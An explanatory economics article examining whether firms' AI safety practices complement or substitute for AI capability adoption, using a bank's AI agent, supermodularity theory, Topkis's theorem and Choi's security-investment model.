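# Are AI safety practices complements or substitutes to capability adoption inside firms?

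## The question and what is being compared

A firm that adopts artificial intelligence (AI) must decide how much the technology may do and how much to spend on preventing it from doing damage. Suppose a bank wants to use an AI agent on its customers' accounts. An agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. At its most cautious, the bank would let the agent only read balances and explain them to customers. It could also let the agent draft payments and refunds for a clerk to approve, or move money without approval. Each additional permission saves more staff time but creates more ways to lose money. The agent could pay the wrong person or follow an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in an email.

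The bank also has to choose its precautions. It can test the agent on thousands of invented requests before customers use it, log every action, build a permission system that keeps the agent out of accounts it shouldn't access, and pay staff to review a sample of its work. All of these precautions cost money, and some slow the agent down. The bank can combine wide powers with light controls or narrow powers with heavy ones.

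Economists call two activities complements when each raises the profit from doing more of the other, and substitutes when each lowers it. If safety and capability are complements, a firm that moves to more powerful AI has its own reason to take more care. If they are substitutes, doing more of one gives the firm a reason to do less of the other.

### What the firm chooses

Capability adoption is a firm's decision to use, extend or build more powerful AI. It covers how widely the firm uses AI and how much it lets the AI do. For example, a bank with an AI agent adopts more capability when it offers the agent to all its customers instead of a pilot group, replaces the underlying model with a stronger one, or lets the agent send payments that a clerk used to send.

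Safety practices fall into three groups:

- Monitoring means watching AI systems in use. The bank's action logs belong here, along with automatic alerts on odd payments and the staff who look into them.
- Evaluation means testing systems before and after release. The bank might hire people to try to trick the agent, and repeat its tests whenever the supplier updates the model.
- Governance means the rules, roles and access limits around the system, such as a named executive who must approve any new power for the agent, a permission system, and a procedure for switching the agent off.

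Access limits are hard to classify because a £200 cap on an agent's payments is a precaution but also determines how much the agent may do. If a researcher counts the cap as a safety practice, lowering it increases safety and reduces adoption by definition, whatever the firm's actual behaviour. It is cleaner to count the size and kind of payment the agent may make as adoption, and the controls that enforce the bank's limits, whatever their level, as safety.

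The bank is a deployer, a firm that uses AI systems in its business and usually buys them from others. Most firms that use AI are in this position. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in June 2026 that industries most commonly adopted AI through free software and software from outside suppliers. A deployer can rarely change how a model was trained, but it can control what data the system can reach, what actions it can take, and who checks the results. It may also rely on the supplier's testing and do less itself, which is reasonable only to the extent that the supplier tested for the deployer's intended use.

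A frontier developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains and releases the most capable general-purpose models. For such a company, adopting capability means training a stronger model, releasing it to more people, or using it for more work inside the company. Its safety practices include testing whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack, monitoring customers for misuse, and setting rules about when to hold back a release.

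The trade-off is tighter at an AI developer than at the bank because the same researchers and computing chips can make a model stronger or examine it for dangers. The people who review suspicious payments at a bank could not have built its agent. The bank also bears much of the cost when its agent misdirects a payment, through refunds, fines and lost customers. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network, most of the harm falls on the hospital and its patients, who may have no dealings with the developer. Evidence about one kind of firm may therefore not apply to the other.

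### How many firms face the choice

The U.S. Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that the share of employers answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% in the period that ended on November 1, 2026. In finance and insurance, the bank's own sector, the share was already 33.9% in early May, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

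The ONS estimates that about 35% of British businesses with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023. A separate government survey put the share at 32%, double that of a year earlier, according to *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026). Interviewers telephoned 3,503 businesses for that survey between January and April, according to *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026).

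Eurostat found that 20% of EU enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). That count is a year old, and adoption has since risen sharply in at least one member state. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 17 percentage points in one year.

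These numbers measure different things. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording of the American question. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and after that about AI in any business function. Among firms with 250 or more employees, about 12% said yes under the old wording in September 2025 and about 30% under the new wording by February 2026. Much of that jump must come from the change in the question. The share then rose under the same wording to about 40% in October 2026, and that growth is easier to believe. That month the Bureau changed the question again, to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", after an executive order required the new term, and the overall share barely moved.

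Who answers the survey matters at least as much. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, and 69% said their firms used AI. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026) puts the share for the United States alone at 78%. The Census Bureau's survey found 18% over almost the same months. Part of the gap reflects the size of the firms in each sample. The 18% rises to 32% when *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, weights firms by number of employees. The ONS suggests that executives also give higher figures because they consider the whole company and say yes if anyone in it uses AI, while lower estimates tend to pick up direct use by workers or particular departments.

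Payment records from one company, Ramp, show that more than half of the businesses in its transaction sample paid for an AI product in September 2026. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports this as a share of all businesses, but the data cover only Ramp's sample, as Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026*.

The larger problem for the safety question is that nearly all these counts measure how many firms use AI, and very few measure how much the AI is allowed to do. A shop whose owner drafts emails with a free chatbot counts the same as a bank whose AI agent moves money. The little evidence on depth of use suggests that the shop is more typical. Only 10% of the British businesses that use AI told the ONS that they use it extensively, or three or four in every hundred businesses with ten or more employees. The question is new, though, and large firms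 were often unsure of the answer. *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports a European Commission survey of small and mid-sized companies, in which 42% used AI or software that helps to manage staff but only 2% fully automated decisions.

Some employees also use AI without any decision by the firm. The ONS found that 55% of employees in Great Britain use AI for work or education, well above the share of businesses that report using it. Use for education accounts for some of the difference, and staff who use AI tools on their own initiative probably account for some of the rest. A firm cannot monitor or test a system that it does not know its staff are using.

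### Three questions about the same bank

People who ask whether safety and capability go together may be asking whether safety practices raise the profit from AI, whether firms adopt safety practices and AI together, or whether firms keep safety practices when money or time runs short. Some invented figures for the bank show how the answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another.

Suppose an agent that only reads accounts earns the bank £2 million a year, with or without controls. Letting it move money on its own would save £10 million a year in staff time, but without controls, wrong and fraudulent payments would cost £12 million. A package of testing, logging and alerts would cost £4 million a year and cut those losses to £3 million. The wider powers would therefore lose the bank £2 million a year without the package and earn it £3 million with it. Because the package makes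 the wider powers more profitable than only reading accounts, the controls and the agent's powers are complements at this bank.

That answer applies to this package and this agent, but not necessarily to safety in general. Suppose the bank later buys a more reliable model, which loses only £2 million without controls and so earns £8 million. If a clerk has to check every payment, the bank avoids nearly all the losses but also gives up most of the saving in staff time, and the agent earns perhaps £3 million. Moving up from the read-only agent is then worth £6 million without the clerk and £1 million with one. Checking every payment by hand is now a substitute for the agent's powers, even though logs and alerts were a complement to them in the same bank.

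Economists say that banks jointly adopt controls and capable agents when they adopt the two together, whatever the cause. Profit is only one possible cause. A large bank has more agents and more auditors than a small one because it is larger, and a supervisor may require logs from every bank whether or not the logs are profitable. Banks may also fail to adopt controls and agents together when the combination would be profitable. If the retail division launches an agent in March and the risk department fixed its budget the previous autumn, the agent will run for months without the controls that would have made it profitable. A survey can establish joint adoption fairly easily, but joint adoption alone isn't enough to show that controls and agents are complements.

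Suppose that head office wants £2 million of savings this year. Half of the £4 million package pays for the people who investigate alerts. Dismissing them saves £2 million immediately but adds £5 million in losses, most of which arrive the following year as customers' claims. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's costs has good reason to make the cut, even though it leaves the bank £3 million worse off. This is crowding out, in which one activity shrinks because another has taken its money, staff or time, and here the two activities are complements. A bank that thought this through would narrow the agent's powers when it dismissed the investigators, since those powers were profitable only with the controls in place. But the agent's savings also appear in this year's accounts, so the same manager has little reason to give them up.

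Regulators need to know which of these situations they face. If controls pay for themselves, firms will adopt many of them on their own, and a rule that makes controls cheaper or more common may also lead firms to use more AI. If firms drop controls under pressure, or if the losses fall on people outside the firm, good advice will change little, and regulators have to set a minimum and check that firms keep to it when budgets are tight.

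## How complementarity theory predicts joint adoption

To decide whether two practices are complements, economists compare a firm's profit under four combinations: both practices, neither, and each one alone. Write π(x, y) for the bank's yearly profit in millions of pounds. Let x be 1 if the agent may move money and 0 if it only reads accounts. Let y be 1 if the bank has its package of testing, logging and alerts, and 0 if it doesn't. The agent's powers and the controls are complements if

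π(1,1) − π(0,1) ≥ π(1,0) − π(0,0).

The left side is the gain from wider powers at a bank with controls, and the right side is the same gain at a bank without them. In the earlier figures π(1,1) is 3 and π(1,0) is −2, while π(0,1) and π(0,0) are both 2 because the read-only agent earns the same either way. Wider powers therefore gain the bank 1 with controls and lose it 4 without them, so the two are complements. (If the bank had to pay the £4 million for controls even when the agent moved no money, π(0,1) would be −2 and the difference would be larger still.)

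Rearranging the terms gives π(1,1) − π(1,0) ≥ π(0,1) − π(0,0), which means the gain from controls is at least as large at a bank with a powerful agent as at a bank with a read-only one. So if controls make AI more valuable to a firm, AI makes controls more valuable by the same amount.

The inequality is reversed for substitutes, such as the agent's powers and the clerk who checks every payment. Neither definition determines whether a practice is worth its price, so a firm may find that monitoring complements its AI and still think it too expensive.

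A profit function is supermodular if all its activities are complements or do not interact. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, the Stanford economists who brought this mathematics into the study of firms, allowed for activities that do not interact. *Testing for complementarity and substitutability in the case of multiple practices* (Lokshin, Carree and Belderbos, 2007) uses a stricter definition of complements, in which one practice must raise the return to the other in at least some circumstances.

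Whether two activities are complements can also depend on the scale used to measure their payoff. *Lecture Notes on Supermodular Games* (Yildiz, 2010) gives an example where the payoff is 3 from doing both activities, 1 from doing either alone and 0 from doing neither. The second activity adds 2 if the first is present and 1 if it isn't, so they are complements. If we take the square root of every payoff, the second activity adds about 0.73 if the first is present and 1 if it isn't, so they become substitutes. A researcher who transforms profit before comparing firms can therefore change whether two activities appear to be complements.

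### A worked example

Few of these choices are yes-or-no. The bank can let its agent make payments of any size, and can review 1% of them or 20%. For continuous choices, complementarity is measured by the cross-partial derivative ∂²π/∂x∂y, which is how much the profit from a little more AI changes when the firm adds a little more safety. AI and safety are complements if the derivative is positive and substitutes if it is negative.

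Here is about the simplest profit function with such an interaction:

π = ax + by + cxy − x²/2 − y²/2

Now x and y are amounts, in arbitrary units. The number a is the net profit from the first bit of AI at a firm with no safety practices, and b is the net profit from the first bit of safety at a firm with no AI. The squared terms make each further unit worth less than the last. The cross-partial derivative is c, so AI and safety are complements if c is positive and substitutes if it is negative.

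The firm adds AI until a little more would earn nothing, which happens at x = a + cy. In the same way it adds safety until y = b + cx. Solving the two equations together gives

x = (a + bc)/(1 − c²) and y = (b + ac)/(1 − c²),

as long as c is between −1 and 1 and neither answer is negative.

Let a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0.5. The firm does best with x = 3.33 and y = 2.67. If a better model then raises a to 3, the best choice becomes x = 4.67 and y = 3.33. Safety practices are no cheaper and b is still 1, but the firm adopts more of them because it has more AI for them to protect.

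The firm may not reach its new levels of AI and safety at once. If the safety budget is fixed until next year, AI rises to 4.33 and safety stays at 2.67. When the budget comes up for review, the extra AI makes more safety worthwhile, which makes more AI worthwhile, and so on in shrinking steps until AI reaches 4.67 and safety reaches 3.33. Economists call this the LeChatelier principle, which says that a firm responds more strongly to a change once it can adjust everything. *Lecture 6*, from an economics course at the University of Wisconsin, proves it for two inputs, whether they are complements or substitutes. A survey taken just after the new model's release would therefore find more AI and no more safety, even at a firm where the two are complements.

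If safety and AI are substitutes, the firm adopts less safety when AI improves. Suppose c = −0.5, so that safety gets in the way of AI, as the clerk did. With a = 1 and b = 1, the firm chooses 0.67 of each. When a rises to 2, AI rises to 2 and safety falls to 0, although safety practices cost no more than before. If c were 0, the same improvement would leave safety at 1.

A rise in the cost of safety also lowers AI use if the two are complements and raises it if they are substitutes. Suppose each unit of safety costs 0.5 more, which lowers b from 1 to 0.5. When the two are complements (c = 0.5, a = 2), safety falls from 2.67 to 2 and AI use falls from 3.33 to 3. The firm watches its agents less closely because watching them costs more, so it gives them less to do. When they are substitutes (c = −0.5, a = 1), safety falls from 0.67 to 0 and AI use rises from 0.67 to 1. The equation x = a +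 cy holds regardless of what determines y, so a legal minimum that raises safety would also raise AI use if the two are complements and lower it if they are substitutes.

### Topkis's theorem

These results might seem to depend on a convenient formula. Donald Topkis, an operations researcher, showed in the 1970s that they mostly don't. *Strategic complementarity in games* (2024) traces the economic theory of complements back to his papers of 1978 and 1979. Topkis's theorem has three conditions:

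- The profit function is supermodular in the firm's choices.
- The outside change, such as a better model, raises the gain from at least one choice and lowers the gain from none.
- The combinations open to the firm form a lattice. If the firm can choose either of two combinations, it can also choose the larger amount of each activity from the two, or the smaller amount of each.

If all three conditions hold, the firm's best amount of every activity rises or stays the same. This result doesn't require a smooth profit function or diminishing returns.

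Suppose a firm's best choice is three units of AI and three of safety (x = 3, y = 3), and someone predicts that better AI will move it to x = 4 and y = 2. Before the improvement, the firm could have chosen two units of safety but preferred three, so the third unit was worth having. Because AI and safety are complements, that unit is worth at least as much at x = 4 as at x = 3, and we assume that better AI doesn't lower its value. The firm therefore earns at least as much at x = 4 and y = 3 as at x = 4 and y = 2, so it has no reason to cut safety.

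*Lecture 6* shows that the theorem also applies to two substitutes if the sign of one is reversed. If AI and safety are substitutes, AI is more profitable with less safety. AI and "less safety" are therefore complements, so better AI leads the firm to choose more AI and less safety.

Counting a substitute in reverse, so that less of it counts as more, may not turn every activity into a complement when there are three or more. Suppose the bank chooses the AI agent's powers, the number of automatic alerts and the number of manual checks by clerks. Alerts complement the agent's powers, and manual checks substitute for them. If alerts also substitute for manual checks, counting manual checks in reverse makes all three complements. Better AI then leads to wider powers, more alerts and fewer manual checks, so safety rises if measured by alerts and falls if measured by manual checks. But if the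 clerks work from the alerts, alerts and manual checks make each other more valuable, and no choice of which activities to count in reverse makes all three complements. Better AI then gives the bank a reason to add alerts and cut manual checks, but the extra alerts give it a reason to add manual checks, so the theorem gives no prediction.

Two activities can also be complements over one range and substitutes over another. The first controls may make it possible for an agent to move money at all, while the tenth approval step may cancel most of the time the agent saves. Predictions then hold only for small changes from the firm's current levels of the two activities.

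For AI, the condition about the outside change probably fails most often. A new model can be more capable, more reliable or both. Greater capability raises a, while greater reliability lowers b because controls have fewer mistakes to catch. If a rises from 2 to 3 in the worked example while b falls from 1 to 0.5, the firm chooses x = 4.33 and y = 2.67, the same amount of safety as before. If b falls further, safety falls too, even though c is still 0.5 and safety and capability are still complements. So when a firm relaxes its controls after buying a more reliable model, that doesn't show that safety and capability are substitutes, because the firm may just have fewer mistakes to catch.

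### Why practices come in clusters

Milgrom and Roberts used the theory in 1990 to explain a change in American manufacturing. As *Lecture 6* summarises it, factories were adopting programmable equipment, smaller batches, shorter production cycles and broader product lines, along with new policies on quality and staff. Small batches cost less when a factory can switch machines between products quickly. They make it cheaper to offer many products, and a broader product line makes quick switching more valuable. A fall in the price of programmable machines would therefore encourage a factory to adopt the whole set, including practices whose own costs had not changed.

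Across many firms, AI adoption and safety practices therefore cluster together. In the worked example, a firm with a = 2 has less AI and less safety than a firm with a = 3, so a researcher comparing the two firms would see both activities rise together. But firm size alone can produce the same pattern. With c = 0, a firm with a = 2 and b = 1 chooses 2 units of AI and 1 of safety, and a larger firm with a = 3 and b = 2 chooses 3 units of AI and 2 of safety.

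The theory also explains why changing one practice at a time can fail. At the bank, giving the agent wider powers alone loses money, adding controls alone gains nothing, and doing both raises profit. If the retail division decides about the agent and the risk department decides about controls, neither gains by moving first, and the bank keeps its read-only agent. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Matrix of Change* restates Milgrom and Roberts's result for managers, explaining that interactions between practices can make it impossible to introduce a complex new system if each part of the firm acts separately, so someone has to coordinate the change. In 1995, Milgrom and Roberts applied the theory to Lincoln Electric, a welding equipment maker known for paying its workers by the piece. A rival that copies the piece rates but not the policies that accompany them can't count on getting Lincoln's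 results.

Not every firm faces this trap. In the quadratic example, profit has only one peak, so a firm that improves one activity at a time gains at each step and reaches the best combination. Partial change fails when a firm can only make large changes, as at the bank, or when returns increase over some range. A bank that could start with £50 payments and a few alerts might avoid the trap.

The evidence on partial change is mixed. *Change and complementarities in the new competitive landscape*, a study of European firms between 1992 and 1996, found that piecemeal changes mostly brought little benefit, while firms that made the full set performed well. Better-run firms may have been more likely to make every change, which would produce the same pattern. Information technology, the closest thing in the study to AI, was an exception because it brought benefits without much reorganisation.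 If the same is true of AI, a firm has less reason to delay adopting it until its controls are ready.

*IT, Organization and Labor Demand* treats cheaper computers, reorganised work and new or better services as a cluster of complements, and argues that firms found it very hard to profit from installing computers while making the same products. On this account, a firm probably spends much more on the whole cluster than on the computers, so a firm that budgets only for an AI subscription may be leaving out most of the cost. However, the paper's cluster covers jobs and services, not safety.

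The interaction between two practices can also depend on whether a third is present, as Lokshin and colleagues show. At the bank, logs may make a powerful agent more valuable only if the bank also employs people to read them. If it buys the logs but cuts those people, it might conclude that monitoring isn't worth the money, even though it has only tested logs without the people to read them.

The standard survey of the field is *Complementarity in Organizations* (Brynjolfsson and Milgrom, 2012), a chapter of *The Handbook of Organizational Economics* that covers both the theory and ways to test it. Both are needed, because the theory explains what follows if c is positive but offers little guidance on when it will be. *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of the empirical literature, makes the same criticism of complementarity research in general.

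### Complements that arrive at different times

Firms needn't adopt even strong complements at the same time. *Optimal Adoption of Complementary Technologies* (Stolyarov and Jovanovic, 2000) studies a firm that needs two inputs and pays a fixed cost each time it upgrades either one. The firm may do best to upgrade them at different dates. Suppose a monitoring platform is expensive for a bank to install and a new model is cheap. The bank might buy a larger platform than it needs, then change models several times before replacing the platform. In most years, the bank would adopt more capability and no new safety practice.

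Learning has a similar effect. In *Learning, Complementarities, and Asynchronous Use of Technology*, the same two economists point out that if one input takes time to master, the firm wastes money by buying the others before it can use them fully. A bank whose staff need a year to learn a monitoring system should buy that system first and the powerful agent later. Battisti, Rabbiosi and Colombo (2015), in *Simultaneous Versus Sequential Complementarity in the Adoption of Technological and Organizational Innovations*, likewise argue that firms may do better to adopt complementary innovations in sequence.

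Complementarity theory is hard to refute from adoption dates alone, because a year's gap between deploying an agent and adding its controls could reflect either sensible planning or neglect. What the bank allowed the agent to do during that year is better evidence.

### What a fixed budget changes

So far the firm could spend as much as was worthwhile, and with a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0.5 it chose 6 units of AI and safety in total. Suppose instead that it can't hire more engineers this year and has four teams to divide between AI and safety. Then x + y = 4, and the firm does best with x = 2.33 and y = 1.67.

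When a rises to 3, AI rises to 2.67 and safety falls to 1.33. The firm cuts safety even though c is still 0.5 and each activity makes the other more valuable. Activities that are complements in profit can crowd each other out when they compete for staff and time.

Topkis's theorem allows this because the set of choices within a budget is not a lattice. A firm with six teams can choose four units of AI and no safety, or four units of safety and no AI, but a lattice would also have to include the larger amount of each, which is four of both and takes eight teams. Yildiz makes the same point with a budget of 1. The numerical argument for the theorem fails for the same reason. It ruled out a move from x = 3, y = 3 to x = 4, y = 2 because x = 4, y = 3 would be at least as good, but a firm with six teams can't choose x = 4, y = 3.

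With the total fixed at 4 teams, the theorem predicts the cut in safety. The firm has only one decision to make, because assigning x teams to AI leaves y = 4 − x for safety. Better AI raises the gain from moving a team to AI, so x rises and y falls. Stronger complementarity makes the fall smaller but doesn't prevent it. With c = 0.9, safety falls by 0.26 instead of 0.33.

A larger budget would prevent this crowding out. If the firm's total budget grew from 4 to 4.67 as *a* rose to 3, the firm could raise AI to 3 and leave safety at 1.67. It would also have a good reason to expand the budget, because the improvement doubles the profit from one more unit, from 0.5 to 1. Crowding out should therefore fade in firms that can hire or borrow easily, but it may not in firms that depend on scarce specialists, as frontier developers do.

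*Comparative Statics with Concave and Supermodular Functions* (Quah, 2003) extends the theory to changes in the total budget by adding an assumption of diminishing returns. Under this assumption, a firm with a supermodular profit function does more of both activities when its total budget rises and less of both when it falls. In the worked example, cutting the total from 4 to 3 reduces AI from 2.33 to 1.83 and safety from 1.67 to 1.17. *The Comparative Statics of Constrained Optimization Problems* (Quah, 2007) develops a more general way to compare sets of constraints.

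### Telling the cases apart

The table lists the predictions, with AI first and safety second in each cell. The substitutes start at a = 1 and the complements at a = 2, and b starts at 1 in every case. Better AI raises a by 1, and more expensive safety lowers b by 0.5. In the last row, firms that previously had no spending cap face one set a quarter below what they were spending.

| Change | Complements, no cap | Substitutes, no cap | Complements, total fixed at 4 |
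|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3.33, 2.67 | 0.67, 0.67 | 2.33, 1.67 |
| Better AI | 4.67, 3.33 | 2.00, 0 | 2.67, 1.33 |
| Dearer safety | 3.00, 2.00 | 1.00, 0 | 2.50, 1.50 |
| Total a quarter smaller | 2.58, 1.92 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.83, 1.17 |

When a firm can spend freely, its response to better AI or more expensive safety practices shows whether AI and safety are complements or substitutes. This test fails if the firm's total budget is fixed, because AI adoption then rises and safety adoption falls in either case.

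The table assumes that when safety becomes more expensive, the increase doesn't use engineers' time, as with a licence fee paid from another budget. If each unit of safety instead takes one and a half teams, the firm with four teams reduces both AI and safety, to 2.11 and 1.26 units. Anyone using a price rise as evidence therefore needs to know whether it uses engineers' time or money from another budget.

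A smaller total budget lowers both safety practices and capability adoption in every column, so a fall in both is little evidence of whether they are complements. A rise in one of them would be informative, because it can't happen when they are complements with diminishing returns, but it can when they are close enough substitutes. For example, a bank that loses the money for manual checks may drop them and give its agent more to do.

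A firm that cuts safety practices as AI improves is the hardest case to interpret. It may have decided that the controls get in the way, or it may value them but have nobody free to run them. Seeing how it spends extra money would help distinguish the two. A firm short of staff would put some of the money into safety, while a firm already spending as much as it wanted on safety would not increase that spending.

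## How better controls can make a firm use more AI

Whether AI and safety are complements depends on the sign of c, which we have not yet explained. One reason c could be positive is that controls limit the damage from a break-in. If a fraudster takes over a bank's agent, the bank's loss depends on which accounts and systems the agent can reach. A bank that has separated its systems from one another loses less, so it can accept the risk of using agents in more places.

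Choi (2026) models this idea mathematically in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*. The model also implies that, at a firm with weak controls, better AI can reduce the amount of AI worth using.

### Choi's model

Choi extends a standard model of security spending from Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, which asks how much a firm should spend to protect a given set of information. If the firm spends nothing, a breach has probability v and would cost L, so the expected loss is vL. The firm should spend until one more pound reduces the expected loss by exactly a pound. For two broad classes of breach probability, the best amount never exceeds about 37% of vL, as *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains. The business school at Gordon and Loeb's university still offers executives this ceiling as a benchmark for their budgets (Maryland Smith, 2026).

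Gordon and Loeb take the vulnerability and the potential loss as fixed. In Choi's model the firm changes both when it decides how widely to use AI. The firm chooses the first two of these quantities and takes the other three as given:

- α is deployment, or how widely the firm uses AI.
- d is security spending, which pays for monitoring, detecting threats, responding to incidents and enforcing access rules.
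- θ is the capability of the AI.
- μ is readiness. Standard procedures and redesigned work raise it, and they make AI more useful without making a breach worse.
- λ is breach loss, the damage a successful attack does for a given amount and capability of AI. Past governance work lowers it, for example by separating databases or by giving each system only the access it needs.

The firm's profit is

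π = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d.

The first two terms are the value of using AI minus the growing difficulty of fitting it into more of the firm. The fraction α/(α + d) is the probability that an attack succeeds. It is 1 if the firm spends nothing on security and 0.5 if d equals α. Choi interprets it as the share of AI-related exposure left undefended, so a value of 1 doesn't mean the whole firm is certain to be breached. Multiplying the fraction by the damage, λαθ, gives the expected loss. The last term is the firm's spending on security.

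Greater capability raises both the value of AI and the damage it can do, because of what Choi calls the governance–capability gap. The most valuable jobs for a more capable AI tend to need more data and more authority to act. A firm whose controls haven't kept up can't grant that access and also contain the consequences. Among organisations with an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper access controls, according to Claims Journal (2026).

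One more unit of security spending costs 1 and reduces the expected loss by λθα²/(α + d)². Setting the two equal gives the best level of spending:

d* = α(√(λθ) − 1) if λθ > 1, and d* = 0 otherwise.

If λθ is 1 or less, even the first unit of security saves less than it costs. If λθ is above 1, security spending rises in proportion to deployment. Under this formula, the firm never spends more than 25% of the loss it would expect with no security, a lower ceiling than Gordon and Loeb's.

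With security spending at its best level, the most profitable deployment is

α* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ) if λθ > 1, and α* = μ + θ(1 − λ) otherwise.

Choi assumes that λ is less than μ + 1, because above that level a firm may do best with no AI at all.

### Why better AI can mean less of it

The table applies these formulas to a firm with μ = 2. A breach loss of λ = 2 represents weak governance and λ = 0.5 represents strong governance.

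| | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment, weak governance | 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| Deployment, strong governance | 2.50 | 3.00 | 4.17 |
| Security spending, weak governance | 0.49 | 1.00 | 2.46 |
| Security spending, strong governance | 0 | 0 | 1.73 |
| Profit, weak governance | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Profit, strong governance | 3.13 | 4.50 | 8.70 |
| Expected loss, weak governance | 1.66 | 2.00 | 3.80 |
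| Expected loss, strong governance | 1.25 | 3.00 | 5.90 |

With strong governance, the firm deploys more AI every time the AI improves, but with weak governance it deploys less as θ goes from 1 to 2 and more as θ goes from 2 to 4. In the weak-governance case, that first improvement raises the value each unit of AI produces by 1, but it raises security spending and expected losses by a combined 1.17 per unit, from 1.83 to 3.00, so the firm cuts back. The second improvement raises value by 2 per unit and security spending and expected losses by only 1.66, so the firm expands again.

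Choi calls this fall in deployment the deployment paradox. It happens only if λ is greater than 1 and θ is below λ. Once the firm is paying for security, the combined cost of security and losses grows with the square root of capability. The value of AI grows linearly with capability, so it eventually overtakes that cost.

A firm with weak governance may also refuse an upgrade. At λ = 2, replacing a system of capability θ = 1 with one of θ = 2 cuts profit from 0.69 to 0.50. By Choi's formula, the firm should keep the old system until it can buy one with θ above about 3.3. Choi calls this the sandboxing trap. With stronger governance, at λ = 0.5, the firm would gain from any upgrade.

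This is consistent with Topkis's theorem. Deployment and security spending are complements in Choi's profit function because security saves more when there is more AI to protect. But the theorem also requires that better AI not reduce the gain from either choice, and here it can reduce the gain from deployment. Deployment can therefore fall by 0.17 between θ = 1 and θ = 2 while security spending doubles. Someone who saw only those two changes might mistake AI and safety for substitutes.

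### Governance and capability as complements

The firm's profit at its best deployment is α*²/2. We can test whether governance and capability are complements by comparing the four corners of the table. Raising capability θ from 1 to 4 adds about 0.2 to profit with weak governance and about 5.6 with strong governance. Better governance adds about 2.4 to profit with the weaker AI and 7.8 with the stronger one. Governance and capability are therefore complements in these numbers, so a firm that expects to buy much better AI has reason to prepare by improving its controls.

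This holds even where the paradox applies. At λ = 2, a small reduction in breach loss is worth 0.83 per unit of λ when θ is 1, 1.00 when θ is 2 and 1.90 when θ is 4. The value rises between θ = 1 and θ = 2 even though the firm uses less AI, because governance can prevent more damage per unit of AI.

Choi says in an appendix that governance investment and deployment are "complements, not substitutes". This is right, because deployment always rises when λ falls. For profit, however, governance and capability are not always complements at a firm with very bad controls. With μ = 2, they are complements at every level of capability if λ is at most 2.25, but not always if λ is higher. Reducing λ from 2.9 to 2.5 is worth 0.17 to a firm with θ = 1 but only 0.12 to one with θ = 2, which uses so little AI that it has little to protect.

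Safety practices don't always complement each other either. For a given amount of AI, governance reduces the potential loss from a breach, which makes monitoring less valuable. At θ = 4, better governance lowers the firm's security spending from 2.46 to 1.73, even as the firm uses three times as much AI. A bank that cuts its monitoring budget after separating its databases may be responding to the smaller loss it now faces.

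*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds a similar link without the governance–capability gap. In Tsoy's model, competing firms rent an AI model from one supplier, and each unit of output made with it carries some risk of an accident, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice. Safety training reduces the accident cost per unit, so firms in a larger market, which produce more, invest at least as much in safety as firms in a smaller one. The lower unit cost also encourages a firm to produce more and so to use the AI more.

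Tsoy also finds that when the supplier does more safety training, each customer firm reduces its own by an equivalent amount, so the total rises only after the firms have stopped investing. The analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophic ones. It also assumes that safety training never makes the AI less useful, so it excludes controls that get in the way, such as the clerk who checked every payment.

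### Why losses can rise when controls improve

A firm with better governance loses less on each unit of AI, but it also uses more units. Choi doesn't calculate the combined effect, but it follows from the model, in which the expected loss is α*√(λθ). At θ = 4, cutting λ from 2 to 0.5 raises the expected loss from 3.80 to 5.90.

The expected loss increases because the firm changes both its security spending and its use of AI. If it changed neither, the expected loss would fall from 3.80 to 0.95, a quarter of its old level. But the firm now has less reason to spend on security. If it cut that spending accordingly and kept the same amount of AI, the expected loss would be 1.90, half its old level. The firm also triples its deployment, which triples that loss.

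The firm accepts this because its profit rises from 0.90 to 8.70, but outsiders who bear part of the damage may not. A regulator who looked only at total losses would think the new controls had failed, even though they halved losses per unit of AI.

The same improvement in governance can also reduce the expected loss. With the weaker AI (θ = 1), the loss falls from 1.66 to 1.25. If readiness is higher, with μ at 5 instead of 2, a firm with θ = 4 already uses a lot of AI despite its weak controls. Better governance then raises deployment by about two-thirds, and the expected loss falls from 12.3 to 10.1. The danger of higher losses is therefore greatest at firms where weak controls have limited AI use. At such a firm, with μ = 2 and θ = 4, governance has to cut breach loss by about nine-tenths, from 2 to below 0.18, before the expected loss falls below its starting level of 3.80.

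Risk compensation means using a technology more, or less carefully, because it has become safer. Economists have argued about it for half a century, mostly in connection with cars. In the 1960s and 1970s, the United States required carmakers to fit seat belts and other safety devices. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been 20% higher without them. Sam Peltzman argued in *The effects of automobile safety regulation* (1975) that drivers' responses had cancelled nearly all of the benefit. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and non-fatal accidents increased. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he explains that the rules had made accidents less harmful to drivers, who then took more risks.

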